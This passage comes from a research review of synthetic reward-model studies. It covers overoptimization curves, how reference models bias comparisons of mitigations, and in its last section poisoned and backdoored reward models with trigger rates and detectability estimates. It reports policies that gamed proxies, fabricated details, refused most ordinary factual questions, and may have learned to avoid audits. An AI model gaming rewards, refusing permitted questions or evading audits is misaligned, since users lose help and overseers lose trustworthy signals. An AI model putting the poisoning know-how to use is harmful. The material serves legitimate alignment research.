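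The predicted curve, a + b√(log M), explained 99% of the variation in the peak score for the smallest proxy and 97% for the largest. Curves that rise faster fit much worse. For the 0.6B proxy, a curve based on √M explained 80% and a straight line in M explained 57%. The results were nearly identical when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same responses by their proxy scores.

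They also repeated the experiment for the two smaller proxies with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The fits fell to between 95% and 96%, and a plain logarithm did slightly better for the 0.6B proxy. So the broad pattern of slowly diminishing returns held even with more label noise than estimated for human datasets, but the exact formula was harder to confirm.

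The theorem explains these results less directly than the good fit suggests. It assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, but a real proxy has to generalize from its training prompts to new ones, and the experiment tested that generalization. The reference's scores weren't normally distributed either. They had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the researchers examined. The curve fitted anyway, which is mild evidence that the details of the target don't matter much.

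The slow growth with data therefore needs only a hard target, as does the advice that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Neither determines the actual budget, since nobody knows p for real prompts. In the experiment, the best n was where the Nemotron model's score peaked, so this estimate of how much optimization is safe needs a correct reference, as does the size of the gain.

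A biased reference still puts the peak in the right place if it exaggerates every gain by the same proportion, as in the earlier worked example. But the peak moves if the reference diverges further from people's judgments as optimization continues.

### A reference trained on Reddit votes

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict on which is better, instead of giving each a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied these models in creative writing. They trained their own reference by fine-tuning a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The reference agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

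The reference then labelled about 21,800 further pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 14B on these labels. Answer-only proxies give a verdict immediately. Thinking proxies write out their reasoning first, and the team trained them with reinforcement learning. The team then used each proxy to train a policy of 0.6B to 8B. The policy wrote new pairs of stories, the proxy picked the winners, and DPO updated the policy. The reference compared policy snapshots from every tenth step, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

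Thinking proxies agreed with the reference's labels more often at every size, but answer-only proxies usually produced better policies, with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings and an average lead of 126 points. Agreement with the reference could also mislead the team when it chose between versions of the same proxy. A 4B thinking proxy saved partway through training, with 79.2% agreement, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Using a larger proxy improved policies more reliably. For a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1719 with a 14B answer-only proxy and 1488 with a 4B one.

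Some runs showed clear overoptimization. In one run with a 4B thinking proxy, the policy's rating by its own proxy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the reference fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared.)

This study also suggests that a reference is easier to copy than people. The reference had matched 79% of people's votes on 1,000 story pairs. A 4B thinking proxy, an eighth of the reference's size and trained on a similar amount of data, agreed with the reference on 83% of the same pairs. Noise in the votes probably accounts for some of the difference, but that noise is one reason people are hard to copy. The shared Qwen3 base may also have helped, although the 4B model matched only 60% of the reference's labels before training.

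The reference's judgements of optimized stories are also doubtful. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated answer-only policy had the same opening line. A judge given one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a reader of many stories would notice it.

The team used a 235B Qwen3 model as an outside judge to compare the best answer-only and thinking policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) with 4B proxies and 25 of 40 (63%) with 14B proxies. If accurate, the reference's Elo gaps in those settings (135 and 269 points) imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. The Elo gaps have wide margins of error, and choosing each policy at its peak makes them less reliable. Still, the outside judge's results don't confirm a lead of that size.

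Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the model they started from when stories become unlike those in the training data. The reference and the answer-only proxies all started from Qwen3 models and answer without reasoning, so some of the answer-only lead could be agreement between similar models. The researchers propose testing this by comparing the reference with its own 32B starting model on human stories and on policy stories from early and late in training, but they have not done so.

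They rightly present the ranking of answer-only over thinking proxies as depending on their reference. A claim that either kind leads to better stories needs a correct reference. A hard target seems to be enough to show that a larger proxy helps and that agreement on a fixed test set is a poor guide to which proxy will train the best policy. Frick and colleagues found something similar for benchmark scores, with human voters as the judges.

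### Comparing results across references

The studies agree on the direction of several effects, even though their references range from 6B to 70B and learned from different data.

| Finding | References that support it | Evidence from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quality stalls or falls while the proxy score rises | InstructGPT 6B, AlpacaFarm 7B, Qwen3 32B | Yes, in two experiments |
| More labels help, with diminishing returns | InstructGPT 6B, AlpacaFarm 7B, Nemotron 70B | None in these studies |
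| Larger proxies lead to better policies | InstructGPT 6B, AlpacaFarm 7B, Qwen3 32B (less regular for thinking proxies) | None in these studies |
| A fixed test is a poor guide to a proxy's value in training | Qwen3 32B | Yes, from Frick and colleagues |

The studies disagree on how much optimization is safe. Wolf and colleagues' first policy collapsed at around 200 nats. Raychev and colleagues found that the peak rating rose from 357 to 1122 when they lowered the DPO setting that holds a policy near its starting point from 0.1 to 0.002, and the weakest setting they tried gave the best result. The reference could explain some of this difference, but the studies also used different algorithms, tasks, proxy sizes and amounts of data, so nobody can isolate its effect.

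Studies also disagree about the effect of policy size. Wolf and colleagues justify using only one small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the curve. With Raychev and colleagues' thinking proxies, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8B policy peaked at about step 130, the 4B policy at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. With answer-only proxies, larger policies did better. Since the result changed with the type of proxy while the reference stayed the same, the reference can't be the only cause. The studies also measured progress differently, in KL divergence and in training steps.

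A cleaner test changes only the reference. Ackermann and colleagues did this for summaries by a policy with about 1B parameters, using Skywork v0.2 and then GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the labels and judge the results. They measured how often a policy's summary beat the one in the dataset. PPO raised this win rate from 18% to 63% with Skywork and from 30% to 57% with GPT-4.1 Nano, gains of 45 and 27 points. Three stages of training with their reweighted proxy reached 74% and 70%, so the methods ranked in the same order with both references. The GPT-4.1 Nano results come from a single run. Because the labeller was also the judge in both versions, the test would not reveal an error that the two references share.

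The experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier also changed only the reference, and the downturn almost disappeared when the reference had learned from unaltered labels. Together with the AlpacaFarm result on label noise, this weakens the hard-target defence for the downturn, because a proxy can have trouble copying two references and still produce a sharp fall with one and a plateau with the other. The effects of more data and larger proxies have held up better, although nobody has tested them by changing only the reference.

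## When the reference decides which method wins

A paper that proposes a mitigation usually supports it with a table in which the new method scores higher than its rivals. In a synthetic study, the reference model supplies the scores in that table. If methods A and B each produce a policy, then

reported lead of A = true lead of A + (average reference error on A's responses − average reference error on B's responses).

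An error that is the same for both policies cancels out when they are compared. But mitigations often change a policy's style, for instance by making responses shorter or plainer, and the audits described earlier found that length, formatting and tone affect reward models' scores. The errors will then differ between the two policies.

One method's lead over another is also often small. In one experiment described below, overoptimization cut a policy's win rate from 56% to 21%, while some leads between mitigations were one to three points. A reference bias of three points would barely change the measured drop but could reverse those leads. The earlier worked example showed such a reversal. Evaluators that do worse than guessing, like the worst ones in *Elephant in the Room*, could reverse the ranking of a whole table.

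### A ranking under two references

The study by Ono and colleagues, described earlier, introduces a mitigation called SignCert-PO, which modifies Dr.GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the algorithm subtracts their average proxy score from each response's score to get that response's advantage, A_j. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the proxy score does the most harm when it reverses the advantage's sign.

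The proxy computes a list of numbers h_j for each response and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. SignCert-PO estimates how far the weights would have to move to reverse the sign:

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the average of the eight lists and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is a threshold set from the current batch. Suppose ε is 0.1. A response with an advantage of 0.6 at a distance of 3 from the average has Δ = 0.2 and keeps half its weight. If Δ is only 0.05, the weight is −1, and training pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

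The researchers compared SignCert-PO with plain Dr.GRPO and three other mitigations:

- UWO, the method from Coste and colleagues, averages the scores of three proxies and subtracts a penalty when they disagree.
- BSPO, from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, discourages responses that the starting policy would have been very unlikely to write.
- AdvPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which it estimates from the proxy's training data.

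The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the reference preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset. Skywork v0.2 was the reference for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B (Skywork) | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B (Skywork) | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B (Skywork) | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B (GPT-4.1 Nano) | Summaries, Qwen 3B (GPT-4.1 Nano) | Instructions, Qwen 3B (GPT-4.1 Nano) |
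|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, including all three with GPT-4.1 Nano, but its lead over AdvPO in those three was only 1.2 to 2.9 points. Its results had a standard deviation of up to 4 points across random seeds, and two of the three AdvPO figures come from a single seed.

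The order of the other methods was less stable. On summaries, BSPO beat plain Dr.GRPO by 19 and 11 points with Skywork as the reference, but lost by 14 and 27 points with GPT-4.1 Nano. The change of reference may have caused the reversal, but the study can't rule out other explanations. The policies and proxies were also larger, the BSPO figures for the larger models come from one seed, and Ono and colleagues wrote their own version of BSPO because they found no public code.

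A better test used different models to score the same Pythia 1B summarization policies. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model unrelated to the references, the proxies or the policies, compared their summaries with the dataset's. The ranking of the five methods didn't change. SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO fell from 39 points to 30, and its lead over AdvPO rose from 13 to 19. GPT-4.1 Nano scored only two methods, giving Dr.GRPO 28.6% and SignCert-PO 78.5%. So the main result for this policy doesn't depend on Skywork's final scores.

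SignCert-PO's lead may still depend on Skywork's other roles, because the rescored policies had learned from a proxy trained on Skywork's labels. Each method's settings were also chosen using Skywork's scores. SignCert-PO won 20% of comparisons on this task with the mildest setting tried, about the same as plain Dr.GRPO, and 60% with the best. The size of the lead also depends on when training stops. Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 56% and ended at 21%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62% and ended at 60%. Stopping both at their peaks would reduce the lead from 39 points to 6, and those peaks were identified using Skywork's scores.

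One of the paper's examples shows how hard a score can be to interpret. Asked for Colorado's seven most iconic locations, the SignCert-PO policy gave only seven names, and Skywork scored the list 8.56. The dataset's answer, which also said where each place was, scored 7.81. The UWO policy's answer shared five of SignCert-PO's names but included the Grand Canyon, which is in Arizona, and added three sentences of praise. It scored −16.25. The mistake deserves a penalty, and some readers would also mark down the praise, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed to the 25-point gap.

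### Two references and three outside judges

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, checked their reference against outside judges more thoroughly. They borrow their terms from the economics of regulation. The policy is like a firm, the proxy is like its regulator, and proxy reward that the reference does not support is "rent". Their main measure is the capture index:

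capture index = 1 − (rise in reference score / rise in proxy score).

If optimization raises the proxy score by 2 and the reference score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning 40% of the proxy gain is not reflected in the reference score. An index above 1 means the reference score fell.

The reference was the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 26B and 31B parameters, served as outside judges and agreed with the averaged reference on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. A third judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. It often left a pair undecided by choosing the same position, first or second, after the two responses were swapped. If each undecided pair counts as half an agreement, its rate drops to about 79%.

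The 91.4% figure is weak evidence that the reference is right, because the two Skywork models share a developer and a training pipeline. The judges' figures are more informative, and they are nearly as high as the 89% agreement between the Gemma judges on a subset of the pairs. But no people compared the responses, so the test shows only that the reference agrees with other language models, which may share some of its errors.

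The researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies of 1B to 1.7B parameters against proxies of the same sizes from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. The capture index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. The reference score levelled off rather than collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

The policies' behavior depended on the proxy. Wang and colleagues asked them about roughly 300 things that don't exist, such as a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also stopped answering 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The researchers had matched the two proxies' accuracy on held-out pairs (79.8% each) by training the Qwen one on fewer pairs.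 Equally accurate proxies can therefore produce policies with very different styles, and a ranking of methods that use different proxies depends on how the reference scores each style.

The reference scored invented details well below honest uncertainty when the starting policies gave both kinds of answer. But the study's ordinary evaluation prompts rarely involve things that don't exist, so the reference score levelled off and didn't show that the Qwen-trained policies fabricated nearly every time. If two mitigations differ mainly in how much they encourage fabrication, scores on prompts like these won't show the difference, even if the reference penalizes fabrication.

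Some findings held whichever reference was used. Proxies scored responses from their own base family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other proxies did, but policies didn't exploit a proxy from their own family more successfully. Training proxies on more data helped more than mixing families. With best-of-64, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. The direction of the family results was the same with the averaged reference, with each Skywork model alone and with the judges.

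### When the reference joins the training

The researchers then tested whether using the reference occasionally during training could reduce exploitation. Each response had a probability p of being audited. Unaudited responses received their proxy score, while audited ones received their reference score minus a fine of F times the amount by which their rent exceeded a tolerance. The researchers ran three versions with different values of p and F but kept p × F at 1, so the expected fine was the same. Gary Becker's economic theory of deterrence predicts that all three would have the same effect.

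Training in these runs rewards the policy partly for raising the reference score, so that score is no longer a neutral measure. The policy also optimizes for any errors in the reference, which makes a high reference score as suspect as a high proxy score. The capture index has the same problem because it is calculated from the reference score. Wang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the two Gemma judges, which compared each final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

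| Training condition | Reference score | Capture index | Judges' win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1.67 | 0.41 | 66.6% | 424 |
| Audit 2% of responses, F = 50 | 1.72 | 0.20 | 67.2% | 479 |
| Audit 5%, F = 20 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 70.9% | 416 |
| Audit 20%, F = 5 | 1.90 | 0.11 | 71.4% | 504 |
| Audit suspicious responses, F = 20 | 1.67 | 0.05 | 73.1% | 470 |
| Reference score as the whole reward | 2.24 | −0.26 | 75.7% | 525 |
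| Length penalty | 1.27 | 0.60 | 60.4% | 152 |
| Ensemble of two proxies | 1.78 | 0.22 | 61.4% | 728 |

Rare, severe audits cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20 but raised the judges' win rate by only 0.6 points. The reference score barely changed, so the index fell mainly because the proxy score rose less. Reporting only the index would have made the audits look much more successful than they were.

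Frequent audits with small fines did better than rare audits with large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in p (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). The researchers think rare fines made training unstable because a few heavily fined responses dominated each update. When they audited 5% of responses without fines, the win rate was 68.0%, so most of the benefit at that rate seems to have come from the fines.

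The targeted version audited a response whenever the policy's proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy did. The reference score was the same as with no mitigation, 1.67, but the judges' win rate was 6.5 points higher. There were also 3.7% more responses just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict. This may be an early sign of a policy learning to avoid audits, although the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

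The last two rows are the clearest test of a ranking by reference score, because in these runs the reference's only role in training was to label the proxies' training data. The ensemble gave each response the lower of two scores from proxies of different families. By the reference's measures, it did better than no mitigation, with a higher score (1.78 against 1.67) and about half the capture index, but its win rate with the judges was 5 points lower. Of the eight conditions, the ensemble ranked third by reference score and seventh by the judges.

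The judges may be wrong about the ensemble. They are language models too, and the result comes from two seeds whose win rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The disagreement may also come from the measures, since an average score can rise because of large gains on a few prompts, while a win rate counts every prompt equally. The ensemble's responses averaged 728 tokens under a limit of 1,024, so some were probably cut off, and the judges may have penalized that more than the reference did. The paper doesn't test these explanations.

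The length penalty ranks last on both measures, so that result doesn't depend on the reference. But a penalty tuned over the full run might have done better. The researchers chose its strength in 150-step pilot runs, where responses stayed close to their original length (230 tokens against 240). In the full 600-step runs, responses shrank to 152 tokens.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

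A length penalty can also cause harm that a reference may not detect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3B Llama policy against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the proxy and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response. It tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds each.

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, but the policy's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. The penalty was strong, though. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of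 8 points corresponds to winning more than 99.9% of comparisons, so a response 100 tokens shorter could score much lower on the proxy and still earn more reward.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing one bias gives the others more influence. The best-of-n formula from the earlier section shows a mild version. Suppose a proxy rewards quality h and two irrelevant features, length and confident tone, so that p = h + 0.5(length) + 0.5(confidence) + e. Let h and both features have variance 1, let e have variance 0.25, and let all four be independent. Choosing the best of 16 responses raises confidence by 0.67 standard deviations. If a mitigation removes length from the proxy, confidence rises by 0.72 instead, because the same amount of selection acts on fewer features. The gain in true quality also increases, from 1.33 to 1.44. A reference that also rewards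 confidence with weight 0.5 would measure this improvement as 0.13 instead of 0.11.

In real responses, hedging takes extra words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. The earlier audit by Fein and colleagues found that the Skywork V2 models score hedged answers lower, so using one of them as the reference would probably raise the overconfident policy's score because of its tone. The reference might still lower the score for some of the factual errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower with the Skywork reference. It is therefore uncertain whether the reference would show a net gain or a net loss, and Lamparth and colleagues did not use such a reference in this experiment.

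They also prove that test scores on a fixed set of responses can't settle whether a mitigation worked. They hold the proxy, the mitigation and the test set constant and construct four different starting policies. Every possible score on the test set is identical in the four cases, even for a researcher who knows the true quality of every test response. After optimization, though, the outcomes differ:

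- In the first case, the mitigation succeeds.
- In the second, true quality rises but an unwanted feature also changes.
- In the third, an unwanted feature changes and quality does not improve.
- In the fourth, quality falls without any such change.

A companion theorem gives a sufficient test, in which researchers optimize one policy with the mitigation and one without it, then compare the true quality and every unwanted feature of the two policies' responses. Synthetic studies can do part of this, because they routinely score optimized policies. But their only measure of true quality is the reference score, and the theorem assumes that the measure is correct. With Wang and colleagues' ensemble, average response length rose from 424 tokens to 728. Quality also rose according to the reference but fell according to the judges, so the ensemble belongs to the second case if the reference is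 right and to the third if the judges are.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on mitigation and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. Another 12 reported that optimized policies improved, but did not track other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of optimized policies.

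The researchers tested a published length correction on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the responses to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chat models. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left four of the five models with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the original correlation. The pooled average made the length bias look nearly gone, although the correction had reversed it in most of the models.

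### ArmoRM as the reference for a robustness claim

Hong, Lee and colleagues used ArmoRM for the reference scores in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025). The usual Bradley-Terry loss for training proxies leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and they propose adding a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, multiplied by an adjustable weight. They argue that ordinary training produces some extreme internal values, which make a proxy unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and that the penalty limits these values.

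They trained proxies of 1B to 8B parameters on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models. They then tested the proxies on new prompts, on responses from four other models, and on both together. They also trained a 1.5B policy against each of two 3B proxies, one with the penalty and one without, and used ArmoRM's scores to see which policy improved more. In these tests, the proxy with the penalty did better.

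Hong and colleagues say they chose ArmoRM because it was trained on a wide range of synthetic preference data and because earlier papers, including ArmoRM's own, had reported that it was robust to various biases. The second reason is weaker given that Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured stereotypes in ArmoRM and Skywork's developers suspected a bias towards Llama 3 8B.

A preference for one model family would matter little here, because each comparison pairs two proxies with the same base model. ArmoRM's similarity to the proxies and its training data matter more. It has 8B parameters, as many as the largest proxy, and both are built on Llama models, so it may be unusually easy to copy. Because ArmoRM learned from GPT-4's ratings of UltraFeedback responses, it may also score responses from the 17 original models more reliably than those from the four new ones. Some of the proxies' apparent weakness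 on unfamiliar responses could therefore be due to ArmoRM.

In the paper's last experiment, the researchers trained 8B proxies, with and without the penalty, on Skywork's cleaned collection of preference pairs, most of which ArmoRM had labelled. They then trained policies against both proxies and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares responses. The penalty cut response length by 40% and raised the win rate by 7%. This is better evidence for the method than ArmoRM's scores, because ArmoRM was not the judge. But GPT-4's ratings had helped to train ArmoRM, so the judge was not fully independent of the labels.

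## What a poisoned reference model would do

A poisoned reference model is one that somebody deliberately trained to misjudge certain inputs. A limited search found no published study known to have used one, so the likely effects have to be inferred from experiments on the separate steps, in which researchers poisoned preference pairs, trained a reward model on them and optimized a policy against it. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the poisoned reward models in these experiments did as well as clean ones on ordinary test pairs.

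A planted error can be general or triggered. A general error raises the score of some kind of response whatever the prompt, such as any answer that praises a certain company. It distorts a study as the accidental biases described earlier do, and the same covariance formula gives the size of the distortion. A triggered error appears only when the input has a particular feature, such as an unusual word in the prompt. The model scores all other inputs normally, so the error barely affects a study's averages.

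### Poisoning a reward model

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues planted biases in public preference datasets by adding pairs. Each set of added pairs favored responses that mentioned one of six subjects, among them Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative light. A language model wrote the planted responses, which closely resembled the originals apart from the mention. They added 3,500 pairs to a Reddit dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 pairs to 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs (4.6%).

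Poisoning did not change accuracy on ordinary test pairs, which stayed at 71.8% on Anthropic's data. But when a planted response competed with the response that the original labels favored, the poisoned model chose the planted one 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean model.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added a secret trigger word to some of the prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data and reversed the labels on those pairs, so that the harmful response was labeled as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs (212) cut a 7B reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models were about a point more accurate than the clean one.

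Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B judge to rate responses from 1 to 5 and trained an attacker's model to include a trigger in everything it wrote. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. When the attacker had full control over the judge's data, the score rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Averaging the weights of separately trained judges reduced the attack's success to nearly zero without lowering ordinary performance.

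The poisoned models in these experiments stay accurate on clean inputs, so a high rank on RewardBench doesn't rule out poisoning. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone can't guarantee a judge's integrity.

### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr needed more poisoned data to corrupt a policy than to corrupt a reward model. Their PPO-trained policies gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only once 5% of the pairs were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough if training ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or if the poisoned prompts all concerned the same harmful topic. They suggest that RLHF tolerates small amounts of poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement among human annotators. A reference model labels more consistently than people do, so a lower poisoning rate might be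 enough in a synthetic study, but their experiments don't test this.

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds of best-of-32 training with an 11B policy. In 18 of 24 cases, the policy increasingly mentioned the chosen subject with the intended sentiment. When that sentiment was positive, the policies trained on Anthropic's data did this in at least 95% of their responses. These results overstate what a poisoned reference model could do, because the team had also planted responses in the demonstrations the policy was first trained on. They estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the starting policy already mentioned the subject in more than 5.3% of its responses. The same limit applies to a poisoned reference model, because it can reward a planted response only if the policy writes one.

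Poisoning has had mixed results against methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the internal features of reward models, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to plant a trigger through DPO, and other work that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs had a much weaker effect. A trigger meant to make models express negative views of AI worked on 30% of new prompts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model.

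Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 language models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned pairs and the effect of the poisoning. Larger models were not consistently harder to poison. The effect extended to triggers absent from the poisoned data, and *GREAT* (2025) describes an attack designed to do this. A trigger can therefore be a family of inputs, which would occur more often than one odd word.

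Inspecting the labelled pairs might not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7B model write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, served as the judge, and the researchers labelled as preferred whichever sequence that instruction made most probable. After DPO on these pairs, the first model favored the animal more than a control model did. When the researchers reversed the labels, it favored the animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weak for pandas. The experiment used the same base model for the judge and the trained model, and read the judge's internal probabilities directly, so the result may not carry over to a reference and a proxy from different families.

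### A planted feature that comes with quality

A feature can also get into the labels without the labeller misjudging any pair. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7B policy to respond to prompts containing a common phrase with either good answers that kept using the word "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

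When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the preference pairs only the winning answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the losing one did. The labels record only which answer won, so a proxy trained on these pairs learns to reward the word as well as quality. PPO against that proxy raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

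The researchers then tried three kinds of reward model designed for robustness. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict preferences, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs that combine responses from different prompts. On 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, all three usually gave the answer with "AI" the higher score. RRM did so in 62.6% of pairs, InfoRM in 87.0% and WARM in 96.8%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data did so in 76.9%, so InfoRM and WARM were more biased than the ordinary model.

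The effect comes from the word's link with quality. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, moving from one sample to best-of-16 raised the word's share from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The team also mixed pairs of this type into Anthropic's data, making up 0%, 3% or 5% of the mixture, and the bias emerged at 5%.

A clean reference model does not prevent this. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the version without "AI" higher in about three quarters of the matched pairs, and three other public reward models also disfavored the word. But when the researchers used these models for best-of-n on the trained policy's answers, the word became more common as n grew, because the better answers contained it. In a synthetic study, the reference score and the actual quality would both improve, and researchers would see no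 sign of the planted feature in the results.

Hahm and colleagues also used one of the four public models, SARM, as a "gold" reward model. They ran best-of-n with it to show that two other policies had no link between the word "AI" and quality, and the word became slightly rarer. SARM had scored the answer without "AI" higher in 86% of the matched pairs, so its bias against the word could have hidden a weak link.

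### A trigger in one prompt per thousand

Suppose a poisoned reference model has a trigger that occurs in 0.1% of prompts, and on those prompts the model adds 5 standard deviations to the score of a kind of response the attacker chose. A study with 100,000 labelled pairs, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, would contain about 100 pairs with the trigger. A test of 1,000 prompts would contain one prompt with the trigger on average, and 37% of such tests would contain none.

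If the policy gives the planted kind of response to that one prompt, the mean reference score rises by 5/1,000, or 0.005 standard deviations. The standard error of the mean is 1/√1,000, or 0.032, about six times as large. The test would need about 160,000 prompts for the shift to equal two standard errors.

Also, the proxy can learn the planted preference only from pairs in which exactly one response is of the planted kind. If 10% of the starting policy's responses are of that kind, about 18 of the 100 pairs qualify.

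The table compares the 0.1% in the example with the rates that researchers have found to be effective.

| Poisoned share of training data | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Earlier work cited in *SAFER* | Reversed labels manipulated the model |
| 0.5% | Earlier work cited in *SAFER* | Trigger planted in a policy through DPO |
| 0.5% | Rando and Tramèr | Reward model worse than guessing on triggered prompts |
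| 1% | Tong and colleagues | Judge tripled the score of the attacker's model |
| 1% and 4.6% | Baumgärtner and colleagues | Tilt reached the policy in 18 of 24 cases (demonstrations also poisoned) |
| 3% to 5% | Rando and Tramèr | Trigger reached the policy through PPO |
| 5% | Hahm and colleagues | Best-of-n amplified the planted word |
| 10% | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Trigger worked on 30% and 7% of new prompts |

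The poisoning rate in the example is a third of the lowest rate in the table and a fifth of the rate that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models. A trigger this rare would probably not pass from the reference to the proxy, and would be even less likely to reach the policy. But the number of poisoned examples may matter as well as their share. Rando and Tramèr mention an attack on instruction tuning, a different kind of training, that needed only about 100 examples, although it targeted narrow behaviours.

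Somebody who trains and publishes a reward model can poison as much of the training data as they like, so these rates don't limit them. Their limit is how often the trigger occurs in the prompts of other people's studies. A trigger present in 5% of prompts would put 5,000 poisoned pairs into the same study, which is enough according to most of the table. But it could also shift the mean score by up to 0.25 standard deviations, eight times the standard error, and a comparison with an independent judge would probably expose that.

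### Effects on a study's findings

Findings about the shape of an overoptimization curve would still hold if the trigger were rare, since they depend on averages over ordinary prompts. Claims that a method is safe are most at risk.

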